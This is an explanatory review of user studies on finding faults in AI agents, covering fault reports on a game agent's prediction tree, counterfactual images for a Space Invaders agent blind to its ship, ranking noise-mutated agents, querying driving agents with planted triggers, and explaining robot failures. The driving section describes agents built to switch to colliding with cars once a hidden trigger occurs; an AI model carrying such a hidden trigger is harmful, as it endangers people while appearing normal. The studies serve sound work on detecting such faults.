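More people found each of the ten faults in the AAR/AI group than in the comparison group, and one fault was found only by people in the AAR/AI group. Recall for impossible states, such as the healing base, was 0.258 with AAR/AI and 0.086 without it. For wrong forecasts, such as the one that flips, recall was 0.208 with AAR/AI and 0.075 without it. These figures may be slightly off, because the published list of faults seems to swap the types of two of them, counting the immortal with no building as a wrong forecast and the 23% chance of victory as an impossible state. The swap would hardly matter, because the gap is so similar for both types. Precision was also higher with AAR/AI for each type, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

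A recall of 23% is low for a single user, but several people can search the same tree. If each person had an independent 23% chance of finding a given fault, ten people would all miss it about 7% of the time, compared with 43% at the comparison group's recall of 8%. In practice the chances are not independent, because some faults are hard for everyone to find.

### Why the AAR/AI group found more

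The coin tosses make it unlikely that the AAR/AI group had better players, and the two groups were similar in age, gender and proportion of students. Both also had the same trees, faults and time limits. The process therefore probably caused the improvement. But Khanna and colleagues tested only the whole process, so we cannot tell from their results whether the three questions, the rule about rows or the labels contributed most to the improvement.

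Much of the AAR/AI group's gain came from filing more reports. These players filed about twice as many as the comparison group and earned about 0.35 points per report, compared with 0.26. If the comparison group had filed 13.2 reports each at 0.26 points per report, their recall would have been about 0.17, roughly midway between the two groups' actual results. This estimate is probably too high, since people tend to report the most obvious problems first. AAR/AI players also seem to have filed some reports only to record that they had found nothing. They wrote about 70 labels such as "no problem", around two per person, which would have lowered their precision if the researchers counted these as reports.

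The AAR/AI group also spent significantly longer on both decisions. This is consistent with the process having caused the gain, because finishing each row and answering three questions about every problem naturally takes longer, and the extra time may be part of how the process works. But players with no procedure might have found just as much if someone had told them to check every row and keep looking for another ten minutes. An experiment could test this by giving both groups the same fixed time, or by giving a third group only the rule about rows.

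The scoring may have favoured AAR/AI as well. Half the points were for describing a fault correctly, and players in the AAR/AI group wrote three answers about each problem while the others wrote one description. A player who noticed that a base was healing but described it vaguely could clarify this when she said what should change. The researchers also used the written answers to work out which place a player meant when the marks in the tree were ambiguous. Some of the gap could therefore reflect fuller reporting rather than more faults noticed. Separate results for location and description would help to settle this, but the published averages combine them.

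### The cost to the players

Khanna and colleagues expected AAR/AI to feel like harder work, because in their earlier experiment the explanations that helped people most had also demanded the most effort. At the end of the session they gave the players NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire covering matters such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration. They found no significant difference between the groups on any of the five scales they used, including time pressure, even though the AAR/AI group had spent longer on the task.

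This is encouraging but far from proof that the process adds no effort. Fourteen of the 65 players, eight of them from the AAR/AI group, did not complete the questionnaire, and those who found the session most tiring may have been most likely to skip it. With about 25 completed questionnaires from each group, the researchers could also have missed a moderate difference. They call for further studies, partly because extra effort could be either useful scrutiny or time wasted on the procedure.

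### An easier search than a real one

Khanna and colleagues point out that most of the experiment's other limitations affected both groups equally. These limitations therefore do not explain why one group did better than the other, but they matter for estimating how many faults a user would find in practice.

The players had much less to search than a real user would. The researchers picked the two decisions because they contained suitable faults, then cut each tree down to a part that held every fault on the list. They argue that a controlled comparison required this, since two people who explore a huge tree freely may never look at the same predictions. In the full tree of 3,200 predicted states, a player would first have to find the right area. A set procedure might help more there, because people easily lose their place, or it might become unbearable, because nobody could finish every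 row.

The players also knew that something was wrong, because the researcher had told them that the agent would lose and their task was to look for problems. Someone using an agent at work would often not know whether there was anything to find. People who expect faults are likely to search harder and to report more things that are not faults. All the trees contained faults, so the experiment could not measure how often players would report faults in a tree that had none.

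Other features of the experiment also lowered the scores. Khanna and colleagues attribute the low recall partly to the two-hour session, which they think was too short for the task. They also didn't tell players what counted as a fault or whether the problems they reported were faults, reasoning that programmers have nobody to ask when they debug. Players could mark a problem as "definitely" or "maybe", which encouraged them to report doubtful cases, and the incorrect ones lowered precision.

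Another difficulty is that some of the reports that lowered the players' precision could have been correct. Players could report anything they considered a problem, but they earned points only for the ten faults on the list. A player who objected that the agent should have defended its bottom lane might have been right about the game and still earned nothing. She would also have earned nothing for a genuine fault that the researchers had left off the list. The list may have missed some faults, because Lam and colleagues had found thousands of healing bases in the trees for a single game.

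## How users moved through the tree and labelled what they found

The software logged every click, and players in the AAR/AI group could also label each problem. Khanna and colleagues used the clicks and labels to work out how the 33 players in that group had searched. They had added the label box because AAR/AI seemed to make people search more consistently in pilot sessions, and they wanted to encourage this.

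### One player's path

Khanna and colleagues show the path of one player, P119, who went down to the second level of the tree and inspected the nodes there (the boxes in the diagram) one by one. When a node looked suspicious, P119 followed its branch further down, then returned to the second level and continued until another node looked wrong. This search led to a problem report labelled "bad decisions".

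In a strict top-down search, a person who finds a wrong part then searches only within it. P119 kept returning to higher levels of the tree, which makes more sense when the tree has several faults. It also means that opening the wrong branch wastes some time but does not end the search. However, P119 could still miss a fault under a node that looked normal, such as the damaged base that later heals.

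One player's path isn't enough to tell how most people searched. Other players' click histories suggested similar paths through the tree, but Khanna and colleagues do not report how many players searched this way. The software also set part of the order by making AAR/AI players finish one row before starting another.

### Three ways to spot a fault

Khanna and colleagues compare P119's search to a code walkthrough, in which programmers go through a program step by step and ask whether each step makes sense. P120 checked a forecast in the same way. The agent planned to add a baneling building while the opponent saved its money, yet the agent's estimated chance of winning stayed at 98%. P120 expected the estimate to rise and labelled the problem "Action-prediction incompatibility". This may not have been a fault, because an estimate of 98% has little room to rise.

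Other players checked the numbers. P128 counted nine marines in total but only six "in the game area", and labelled the problem "number". This kind of check needs only simple arithmetic, but the player must be sure that both numbers count the same thing. Nine marine buildings and six living marines, for example, would not be a contradiction. Some checks also depend on the rules of combat. P104 objected to a prediction that the agent would lose three marines and a baneling while the opponent lost only one baneling. But banelings explode on contact and are effective against marines, so the prediction may have been reasonable.

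The third method was to check predictions against the logic of the game. P111 noticed three more marines in one prediction than in another, although "the situations have not changed". The label was "evaluated battlefield error". Khanna and colleagues treat this as a real fault, but none of the ten faults they list concerns the opponent's marines in the bottom lane, where P111 wanted the correction.

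The players often combined these methods. About half of the labels that used game concepts also referred to counting or to the agent's reasoning.

### What the labels contained

Players could write anything in the label box or leave it empty. Two researchers sorted the labels into eight categories, and a label could belong to more than one. They agreed on 85% of the codes in a fifth of the data, and one of them then coded the rest.

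| Category | Examples | Number of labels | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game concepts | "unit disappear", "suddenly immortals" | Over 120 | 0.455 |
| AI concepts | "health prediction", "incorrect decision" | Over 120 | 0.535 |
| Numbered groups | "problem", "problem2" | Over 80 | Small, negative |
| Not a problem after all | "no problem", "ignore this" | About 70 | Small, negative |
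| Place in the tree | "outcome 2", "error row 5a" | Over 30 | Small, negative |
| No attempt to categorise | "abc", "bored" | Over 30 | Small, negative |
| Counting | "nexus health calculation" | Between 6 and about 80 | 0.504 |
| Out of time | "no time" | 6 | Small, negative |

Players used the box about 70 times to label something "not a problem after all", which the researchers had not asked them to do. Spreadsheet users in the earlier experiments could tick a cell to approve it, but these players had no such button, so some used a label instead. Such a note can save a player from checking the same place twice, and a second person can see from it which parts the first has already examined.

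If the researchers counted these notes among the group's roughly 435 reports, leaving them out would raise the group's overall precision from about 0.18 to 0.21.

### What the correlations can show

A correlation of 1 would mean that players' scores rose exactly in line with their use of a kind of label, and 0 would mean no such relationship. The three positive correlations are moderate. Their order means little because, with only 33 players, the true correlation for the one measured at 0.535 could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.23 and 0.74.

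The figures may also be too high. Khanna and colleagues correlated each player's score in a category with their total score. If the category score is the points a player earned on reports with that kind of label, the total includes those points too, so the two scores would tend to rise together even if labels had no effect.

Individual players' scores show how loose the relationship was. P102, who wrote "number off", scored 3 points, below the group's average of about 4.7. P111, who wrote "battlefield counting issues", scored 12. P130, who had the highest score mentioned, 14, wrote "winning percentage", which names part of the display but not what was wrong with it.

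### Does naming one fault help to find the next?

Khanna and colleagues suggest that labels helped players see patterns across faults. The ten known faults did contain patterns. For example, at both decisions the agent predicted more opposing immortals than the opponent's buildings could produce. A player who labelled the first case "too many immortals" would have had a reason to look for the same error at the second decision.

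They offer a possible explanation from research on learning. *Self-explanation* means working out for yourself why something is so, beyond what the material says. Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994), in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, give the example of a pupil who read that the septum divides the heart into two sides. The pupil remarked that it was like a wall that kept the blood from getting mixed up, although the text had not said that the septum keeps the blood from mixing.

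The first evidence that self-explanation helps people learn was a correlation, as is the evidence for labels. In a 1989 experiment, eight college students studied worked examples in physics. The four who later solved more problems had given an average of 15.3 self-explanations per example, and the other four had given 2.8. More able students might simply explain more, so Chi and colleagues tested whether asking students to explain would help. They asked 14 eighth-grade pupils to explain each sentence of a text about blood circulation, while ten others read the text twice. The pupils who explained improved by 32 percentage points on a test, and the others improved by 22. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for school achievement scores. However, the pupils who explained spent an average of two hours and five minutes on the text, while the others spent one hour and six minutes,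 so extra study time may account for part of the gain.

Later research supports the general effect. A meta-analysis described in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, found that prompts to self-explain improved learning by an average of 0.55 standard deviations. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a research summary for teachers, breaks down the same analysis by type of prompt. The effect was 0.87 when learners had to conceptualise the material, which is perhaps closest to writing a label, and 0.42 when they had to justify something. Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr (2017), in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, found small to moderate gains immediately after the exercise, but much less evidence that the gains lasted or occurred reliably in classrooms.

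These studies differ from a search for faults, because filling a gap in a sound textbook usually brings a pupil closer to the truth. A player who fills a gap in a faulty prediction may instead explain the fault away, for example by deciding that a base has healed because the agent repaired it. Looking for patterns is also risky. Williams and Lombrozo propose in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* that explaining leads people to interpret what they learn in terms of unifying patterns. With Rehder, they found in *The Hazards of Explanation* that this can make learning worse when the pattern has exceptions, because people overgeneralise. A player who has written "overconfidence top lane" may start to distrust every high forecast for that lane, including the correct ones.

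A simpler explanation for the correlations is that players who understand the tree are more likely both to find a fault and to have a suitable name for it. The order of events supports this explanation. Players marked a problem before they labelled it, so the label could not have helped them notice that problem, though it could have helped with later ones. Khanna and colleagues present the benefit of labelling as a hypothesis, and their experiment could not test it separately from the rest of AAR/AI.

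### How to test labelling separately

A fair test would give every player the same AAR/AI questions, the same rule about rows and the same fixed time, and assign the label box at random. Players without the box would still explain things to themselves to some extent. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* that experimental procedures tacitly impose this work on users. The test would therefore measure what labels add to the other questions. A third group that could only number its problems would show whether any benefit came from naming a fault or from keeping track of it.

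The trees should contain related faults at successive decisions, so that researchers can test whether a label box makes players who found the first fault more likely to find the second. Researchers should score location and description separately, and include some trees without faults to check whether labels lead players to see false patterns. The experiment would also need more players. If labels raised recall by 0.08, half the standard deviation in the AAR/AI group, each group would need about 63 players for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

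*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes a tool that replays a mission from a person's and an AI agent's points of view, side by side. For example, if the agent kept chopping wood when the person already had enough to build a house, the person can ask a language model which phase of the decision tree the agent was in. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) separates finding defects from labelling them. An AI judge first reports any defect it has evidence for, without a list of categories, and then assigns each one to a pattern and a root cause. People could follow the same order so that they don't look only for defects that fit ready-made categories.

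### A fault report that someone else can check

People who find faults can leave it to others to find the patterns. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, collected reports from many people and let developers look for groups of related errors. Each report therefore has to make sense to someone who did not see the failure, and a description like "Bad decisions" would not tell a developer where to look.

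The AAR/AI questions covered most of the necessary information, but a developer would also need the value on the screen and the value the player expected. P111's report on the marines contains some of this:

| What a report should record | What P111 wrote |
|---|---|
| Place | The bottom lane in the predicted state for round 10, but not which branch |
| Value shown | Three more marines than in the "previous" prediction, which implies six |
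| Value expected | Three opposing marines, to match the previous prediction |
| Suspected cause | "I'm not actually sure why, other than a misprediction" |
| Certainty | Unsure of the cause, but apparently confident that the numbers should match |

The word "previous" is the hardest part to interpret. If P111 meant the state one round earlier, the increase might be correct, because three marine buildings would produce three new marines in a round. If P111 meant the same round on another branch, with the same purchases in that lane, the two predictions contradict each other. Even then, only one of them has to be wrong, and the correct number might not be three.

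A clearer report would name both branches, state that the purchases in the bottom lane were the same, and give the two counts, six and three. It would add that the player was certain of the mismatch but unsure which count was wrong. P111 would not need to know that the transition function makes these predictions, because a developer could work that out from where the mismatch appeared. The developer could also turn the report into a rule for Lam and colleagues' query tool: two branches that start from the same state and have the same purchases in a lane should predict the same soldiers there.

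## Finding planted faults by watching and querying an agent

P111 could compare counts of marines because the agent planned in a tree that people can read. Many learned agents have no such tree, but a user can still watch one play, look at pictures of situations in which it would act differently, or ask for recordings of a particular situation. To test whether this is enough to find a fault, researchers have planted faults in agents and asked people what was wrong.

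Suppose a self-driving car behaves normally until it is in the second lane with another car alongside, and from then on tries to hit other cars. A passenger might notice only that the car is dangerous. After enough journeys, she might also work out what triggers the behavior. She still wouldn't know which component is at fault, and an engineer would need to know that to repair it.

### An agent that could not see its own ship

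In the arcade game Space Invaders, the player moves a green ship along the bottom of the screen, shoots at descending aliens and shelters behind barriers. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, trained one agent normally and another with the ship masked from its view. They had first tried other faults, but people easily spotted two of them: an agent that saw only half the screen played only in that half, and one that could not see bullets hid under the barriers for most of the game. Hiding the barriers made no difference, because the agent learned where they were. The agent that could not see its ship needed 160 million game steps of training, compared with 50 million for the normal agent, but reached almost the same average score.

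The explanation was a *counterfactual state*, an image of the game changed as little as possible so that the agent would choose a different action. In one example, the agent moves left and shoots, but would move right if a certain alien were missing. The user can infer that this alien mattered to the decision. The software makes such an image in three steps:

1. It compresses the agent's internal representation of the screen into a short list of numbers.
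2. It adjusts those numbers to make d² + log(1 − p) as small as possible, where d is the distance from the original numbers and p is the probability that the agent would take the other action. The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as the other action becomes more likely.
3. A separate network redraws the screen to fit the agent's new preferences, and should leave alone anything that did not affect its choice.

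The flawed agent's ship never moved in any of these images, which was the clue to the fault.

Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning took part, about half of them undergraduates. They played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent. They were told that one agent's sensors were malfunctioning, and had to say which agent it was and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. They then studied ten explanations for each agent and ticked the objects it seemed to pay attention to. The software added up their ticks in a chart, and they answered the two questions again.

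Half the participants saw counterfactual states. For the other half, the software searched 25 million recorded frames for the one that was closest to the current frame in the agent's internal representation but in which the agent had acted differently.

| Explanation | Right agent after the videos | Right agent after the explanations | Also named the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual state | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
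| Closest recorded frame | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

The recorded frames were real, but they often differed from the original in many ways at once. Some had extra aliens, and in some the ship had moved. These differences hid the fault, and several participants said the frames confused them. The drop from 19 to 14 could be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that a bad explanation is worse than none.

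Nobody in either group named the ship after watching only the videos. If people had guessed both answers at random, seven or eight of the 60 would have been right. They probably ruled the ship out because both videos showed an agent dodging every bullet, which seems impossible for a player that can't see where it is.

The task was easier than finding an unknown fault because participants knew that exactly one agent was faulty and chose the fault from a list of four. The chart helped, and some participants said it influenced them most. Olson and colleagues also used a stronger setting for the flawed agent's images to make the changes easy to see.

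### Right answers from unsound images

A counterfactual state correctly explains an agent's decision only if the agent would act differently in that state. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) tested this in *GANterfactual-RL* by feeding images made with Olson's method back to the agents. The images produced the intended action only 18% of the time for the normal Space Invaders agent and 17% for the flawed one.

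Huber and colleagues think people could still find the fault because the method leaves irrelevant objects unchanged. A participant who saw ten images in which the ship never moved could conclude that the agent ignored it, even if few of those images would have changed the agent's action. This works when the agent ignores an object completely, but it is less likely to help when the agent sees everything and reacts badly to some of it.

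Huber and colleagues developed a method that produced the intended action more often than Olson's, 70% of the time for the normal agent and 53% for the flawed one. They then tested both methods on a harder problem, using three Pacman agents trained with different rewards. One got the most points for eating blue ghosts, another was rewarded only for eating power pills, and the third was rewarded for surviving. The researchers kept the results of 81 people recruited online, who saw five moments from each agent's play and chose the object that mattered most to it. The average score out of three was 0.8 without counterfactual states, 1.18 with Olson's method and 1.65 with the new one. Some of this gain may come from the exclusions, because the researchers removed seven of the 30 people who saw the new method's counterfactual states and nobody from the group that saw none.

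The same people then chose which agent should play for them, either to score points or to survive. Those who had seen counterfactual states chose no better than the others. Huber and colleagues point out that this choice also requires knowledge of Pacman. An aggressive agent can score more by eating blue ghosts than an agent that survives longer, but people often assume that longer survival means a higher score.

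### Six agents of different strengths

A fault can also make an agent only slightly worse. In *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022) studied how small a difference people could detect. They used a method from software testing, in which programmers make small changes to code, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, and check whether their tests detect them. The researchers made similar changes to an agent that plays a larger version of noughts and crosses, in which a player needs four in a row to win on a nine-by-four board.

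To make a *mutant agent*, the researchers copied the trained neural network and added random noise to the weights (the numbers learned in training) in one layer. The noise averaged zero, and its standard deviation set the size of the changes. They made 24 mutants, one for each combination of four noise levels and six layers. They kept five of these and the original agent, and established the true ranking of the six with a tournament in which each agent played 5,000 games.

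| True rank | Noise (standard deviation) | Layer | Wins in 5,000 games | Participants who ranked it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | 4,470 | 7 of 10 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 3,811 | 5 of 10 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 3 | 2,712 | 3 of 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 2,017 | 3 of 10 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 1,474 | 4 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 503 | 7 of 10 |

The same amount of noise did far more damage in the first layer than in the fifth, so researchers can't set an agent's quality by the noise level alone and have to make many mutants and measure them.

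The ten participants had backgrounds in art, English, finance, engineering and computer science. Each had two hours to rank the six agents from best to worst. They chose which agents played each other, watched the games move by move and answered AAR/AI questions after each game. Three kinds of chart showed the agent's score for every square, which was its estimated chance of winning minus its estimated chance of losing. Participants could see the agent's moves and some of its judgements, but not the network that produced them.

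Dodge and colleagues define *explanation resolution* by analogy with microscopy, where resolution is the shortest distance at which an observer can still tell two points apart. The higher an explanation's resolution, the smaller the difference between agents that people can detect with it. The researchers measure it by adding up how far each agent's assigned rank is from its true rank, over all six agents. Someone who swaps the best two and gets the rest right has an error of two.

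Two participants ranked all six agents correctly. The average error was about four, compared with 11.7 for a random order. Of the 31 wrong placements, 23 were off by one place.

It is unclear how much the charts helped, because every participant had them and could also see who won. The four participants who watched more games and spent less time on each had an average error of 2, while the five who studied fewer games closely averaged 5.6. Both perfect rankings came from the first group. One participant in that group watched 34 games and saw the best agent lose to the worst once but beat it four times. A participant in the second group saw the best agent only in a game it lost, and ranked it third.

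Counting wins works well for finding the better of two agents when they differ greatly in skill. The best agent beat the second-best in 726 of 1,000 games, so after about 11 games it would have a 95% probability of having won more often. The third agent beat the fourth in only 526 of 1,000 games, and reaching the same certainty would take about 1,000 games. A good explanation would be most useful for pairs like the third and fourth agents, which participants found hardest to rank.

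To measure an explanation's resolution properly, researchers would need to show all participants the same games but give the charts to only some participants. Dodge and colleagues calculate an average error for each chart, but only to demonstrate the method, because participants chose their own charts and some groups had only one person.

### Asking for clips of one situation

Users can rank agents without knowing what triggers their mistakes. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a tool for investigating those triggers. Users describe a situation and receive video clips of it. The paper demonstrates the tool on an agent that drives a green car among blue ones on a four-lane road seen from above.

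A user builds a query from drop-down menus. She chooses how the clips should start, how they should end, and optionally something that must change or stay the same in between. For example, she can ask for clips in which the green car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. If the clips show it changing lanes safely, she can add that it must stay behind a car throughout. The menus allow 30,000 different queries.

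The tool searches a library of recorded drives. An expert on the driving task has chosen a set of simple descriptions, such as "lane 1" and "behind", and a program works out which of them are true in each frame. The tool turns the user's query into a logical formula, which for the second example is

lane 1 ∧ behind ∧ X(behind U lane 4).

The symbol ∧ means "and", X means "from the next frame", and U means "until". The car must start in lane 1 behind another car and stay behind a car until it reaches lane 4. The tool reads forward through a recording until it finds a frame where a matching clip could end, then reads backward to find where that clip begins. It needs only recordings of the agent's behaviour, not access to the agent's neural network.

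Amitai and colleagues first checked whether people without training in logic could understand the queries. Forty people recruited online matched queries to videos and written descriptions, with four options per question. On four of the six questions, about 90% answered correctly. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip. This showed that end users can learn to read the menus, but the participants did not look for faults.

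### What set off the dangerous driving?

Amitai and colleagues recruited 13 graduate students to search for faults. All had taken at least one course in AI or machine learning and were chosen partly to stand in for developers, so the results may not apply to people without that training. Eight students used ASQ-IT. The other five used HIGHLIGHTS, which automatically selects clips from moments when the agent's choice of action matters most. These five could only move forwards or backwards through 40 clips in a fixed order.

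Each altered agent combined two trained agents. The car drove normally until a trigger occurred, such as being in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and then the second agent took over. The second agent preferred the top lane in the first altered car and tried to collide with other cars in the other.

The students began with the first car. They had to pick its trigger from four options and describe how its behaviour changed. All eight ASQ-IT users found the trigger, six of them as soon as they queried it. HIGHLIGHTS users had to wait for a relevant clip and mostly chose the option they had seen most often.

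For the second car, the researchers told the students that the fault was an attempt to collide. The students watched two clips that contained the trigger, wrote down what they thought the trigger was, and then used their tool to check. An answer earned three points for the exact trigger, two for including it among several guesses, one for a partly correct answer and nothing for an unrelated one. The final answer had to be a single guess, so it could not earn two points.

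| Result for the second car | ASQ-IT (8 students) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Included the exact trigger in their first guesses | 2 | 4 |
| Gave the exact trigger as their final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average score, first guesses | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score, final answer | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Average clips watched while checking | 30 | 47 |

ASQ-IT users improved and HIGHLIGHTS users got worse, but the groups were very small. If the two tools were equally useful, a final result at least this favourable to ASQ-IT would occur by chance about a third of the time. The scoring also exaggerates the HIGHLIGHTS users' decline. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS users had two points for their first guesses, so they had to pick the right one or lose at least a point.

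The stronger evidence is how the students worked. ASQ-IT users made between two and 12 queries to check their guesses, averaging 6.4. One of them, A3, suspected that the trigger was being above another car, either only in lane 2 or in any lane. A3 first asked for clips of the car in lane 2 and above another car, and saw it start to lose control. A3 then removed the lane from the query, but most of the new clips still showed lane 2, so A3 specified other lanes. A3 also queried lane 2 alone, which ruled out the lane as the whole explanation. A3 correctly concluded that the trigger was the combination of the two conditions.

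A3 kept one condition and changed the other, as in an experiment. This differs from a top-down search, because A3 had no parts of a decision to open. HIGHLIGHTS users often had the right idea but no way to request the clips that would test it. Three of them rejected the correct trigger and chose a broader, only partly correct one. They also complained that clips often showed the moments close to a crash but not what led up to it.

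Some users wanted to exclude a condition, for example by asking for clips in which the car was in any lane except 2, but ASQ-IT's menus did not allow this. Some misunderstood what the clips could show. One of them, A3, at first expected to see whether the car could carry out a request, but the tool returns only clips in which it did. An agent that usually fails to reach lane 4 could therefore look reliable to someone who asks only for clips that end there. One student became more confident in a partly correct answer after watching clips that seemed to support it.

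### From a trigger to a component

These experiments measured different parts of finding a fault:

| Altered agent | Telling that it is flawed | Finding when the flaw shows | Finding the component at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders agent blind to its ship | Measured, as a choice between two agents | Not measured | Measured in part, as a choice of four objects it might not see |
| Agents with added noise | Measured by degree, as a ranking of six | Not measured | Not measured |
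| Driving agents with a trigger | Not measured, since students knew there was a fault | Measured | Not measured |

The people who named the ship came closest to finding the component, but an agent that received the image of the ship and had learned to ignore it could produce the same counterfactual states. A developer would have to repair the input if the image was missing, but retrain the agent if it was ignoring the image. Similarly, a student who named the exact trigger for the driving agent had described when the switch operated, but could not tell from the clips whether there was a switch, because a single badly trained network might behave the same way.

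Participants in the ranking experiment were not asked which layer contained the noise, and the charts would not have shown it. By contrast, the players in Khanna and colleagues' study searched for errors that the agent had mostly made by itself, and they could mark the wrong prediction because the tree displayed it.

Knowing the trigger still helps a developer, who can recreate the situation and examine what the network does there. Planted faults may make finding a trigger look easier than it is, because each driving agent had only one, and it always had the same effect. Dodge and colleagues also warn that random noise may not resemble the systematic errors agents learn in training.

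Amitai and colleagues suggest combining the tools. A user could start with HIGHLIGHTS for an overview, query any behaviour that looks suspicious, and then open an explanation of a single decision within one of the clips. This drill-down would begin with behaviour instead of a tree, but they have not tested whether it leads people to the right component.

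## Explaining robot failures to non-experts

When a robot stops halfway through a task, its user can see that something is wrong, and the robot's software has often recorded which step failed. The user still needs to work out what to do next, since the robot may not move again until she helps it.

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) studied this problem in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, using a simulated robot that carries an object, such as a carton of milk, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. Six causes could stop it. External causes were visible in the scene, such as an object out of reach or hidden behind something else. Internal causes, such as an error in the controller that moves the robot, left no visible sign. Only the internal causes are faults in the strict sense, because a robot can reason correctly and still be unable to reach the carton.

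### What one sentence should contain

Das and colleagues built their explanations from up to three ingredients: the action that failed, the context that made it fail, and the last step the robot had completed. These are shortened versions of the four messages for a hidden object:

| Ingredients | Message |
|---|---|
| Failed action | The robot could not find the object. |
| Failed action and context | The robot could not find the object because it is hidden. |
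| Last completed step and failed action | The robot finished scanning this spot but could not find the object. |
| All three | The robot finished scanning this spot but could not find the object because it is hidden. |

The first message would also be accurate if someone had left the object in another room. From the third, the user learns that the robot finished looking, but she needs one of the two messages with context to know whether to fetch the object or uncover it.

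The researchers recruited 80 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Everyone watched three successful runs and then six failures without explanations, one for each cause. The researchers excluded the ten people who diagnosed all six correctly, assuming they were not novices. That left 13 to 15 people in each of five groups, one for each kind of message and one that never received an explanation. These participants then saw 12 more failures, two for each cause. For each failure, they saw animations of the robot's last actions and three views of the final scene, and had to identify the cause and a remedy.

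The researchers measured how much each person's F1 score improved between the first six failures and the last 12. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

For example, if two objects were hidden and someone answers "hidden" three times, including for both of those objects, her precision for that cause is 2/3, her recall is 1 and her F1 score is 0.8.

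The table shows how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one the researchers found. The rows for context and history each combine two groups.

| Comparison | Identifying the cause | Identifying the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Context against no explanation | 0.12% | 0.7% |
| Context against messages without it | 1.4% | No significant difference reported |
| History against no explanation | 0.3% | 0.6% |

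Context clearly helped people identify the cause. The evidence on remedies is weaker, because the overall tests across the groups were not significant for either context or history. The evidence for history is also weaker than the last row suggests. Half the people who received history also received context, and Das and colleagues report no significant advantage for messages with history over those without it. They still recommend including both context and history.

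Messages with all three ingredients helped people identify both external and internal causes better than no explanation did. For remedies, their advantage was significant only when the cause was internal. This makes sense, because someone looking at the scene may see that a box is hiding the milk but can't see that a controller has failed.

Identifying the cause was partly a reading test, since a message with context includes the cause. Choosing a remedy required more thought, and an earlier experiment gives better evidence that context helps with it. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2020), in *Explainable AI for System Failures*, tested 45 Mechanical Turk workers on similar failures. People who received context chose the right remedy more often than those who were told only which action had failed. But both kinds of explanation made people more confident and made the task seem easier, so a user's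 confidence is a poor guide to whether an explanation contains enough information.

### Explanations written by a model

The researchers wrote all of these messages themselves and knew the true cause each time. In the 2021 paper, they also trained a neural network to write the full three-part explanation. Its input included the names of nearby objects, the robot's speed, its distance from the target and the status of each action. They trained ten versions on 60 simulated runs in the kitchen and tested them on 12 in an office with different objects. On average, the versions produced exactly the right sentence about 82% of the time. They often confused an object that was too far away with one that was too close to other objects. A user who believed the wrong message might move the milk closer when she should have cleared the space around it.

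Das and colleagues then gave the best version's explanations to a new group of Mechanical Turk workers. After the same exclusion, 41 people remained, with 12 to 15 in each of three groups. The generated explanations helped people identify causes much better than no explanation did, with no significant difference between generated and scripted messages. For identifying remedies, scripted messages were significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.038), but the advantage of generated messages narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

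The researchers conclude that the generated explanations are just as effective, but with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. They also picked the best of the ten versions by its score on the 12 office runs, then showed participants those same runs. In a new building, the model would probably make more mistakes than these participants saw.

### Goals, subgoals, steps and actions

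The explanations in these experiments gave one level of detail, and participants could not ask for more. A *behaviour tree*, which programmers use to control robots and game characters, can provide more levels. The actions and checks are at the ends of the branches, and the nodes above them determine the order. A sequence node runs its branches from left to right and succeeds only if all of them succeed. A fallback node runs its branches in turn until one succeeds. Each node reports whether it is running, has succeeded or has failed.

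A behaviour tree contains the instructions that a robot is carrying out, whereas a game-playing agent's search tree contains the possible futures that the agent compares. The robot marks which parts of its tree failed, so a user can find a failed step without judging every part, provided the marks are right.

Han, Giger and colleagues (2021), in *Building the Foundation of Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees*, used a behavior tree for a robot that assembles a kit of gearbox parts. The full tree was too deep to explain node by node, with up to eight levels for picking up a screw, so they sorted its nodes into a goal, subgoals, steps and actions. Their method skips nodes that only repeat an attempt and nodes with the same name as the one below. A person can then get a short answer about one level and ask about another.

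Suppose the robot has to put a large gear into a machine but stops in front of it. A worker asks what the robot's goal is, and it answers that it is building a gearbox kit. She asks how, and it lists three subgoals: insert the large gear, pick up a screw and place the screw. When she asks how it achieves its current subgoal, it answers that it moves to where it can see the chuck (the clamp that holds the gear), detects the chuck and inserts the gear. She asks what went wrong, and it answers that it is retrying and that it could not detect the chuck because "lift torso failed".

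To answer the last question, the software starts at the action in progress and climbs until it reaches a fallback or retry node that has recorded a failure. It then searches the branches below that node for a failed action or check, so the worker does not have to open each step herself. The answer also shows her that the chuck may be fine, because the robot never got into position to see it.

However, the tree stops at the action, so she can't ask why the torso failed to lift, which could be because it was jammed, blocked or disconnected. She also can't drill all the way down by repeatedly asking how the robot does something, because that question works only for the goal and the current subgoal. To go from a step to its actions, she has to ask what the robot is doing now or what went wrong.

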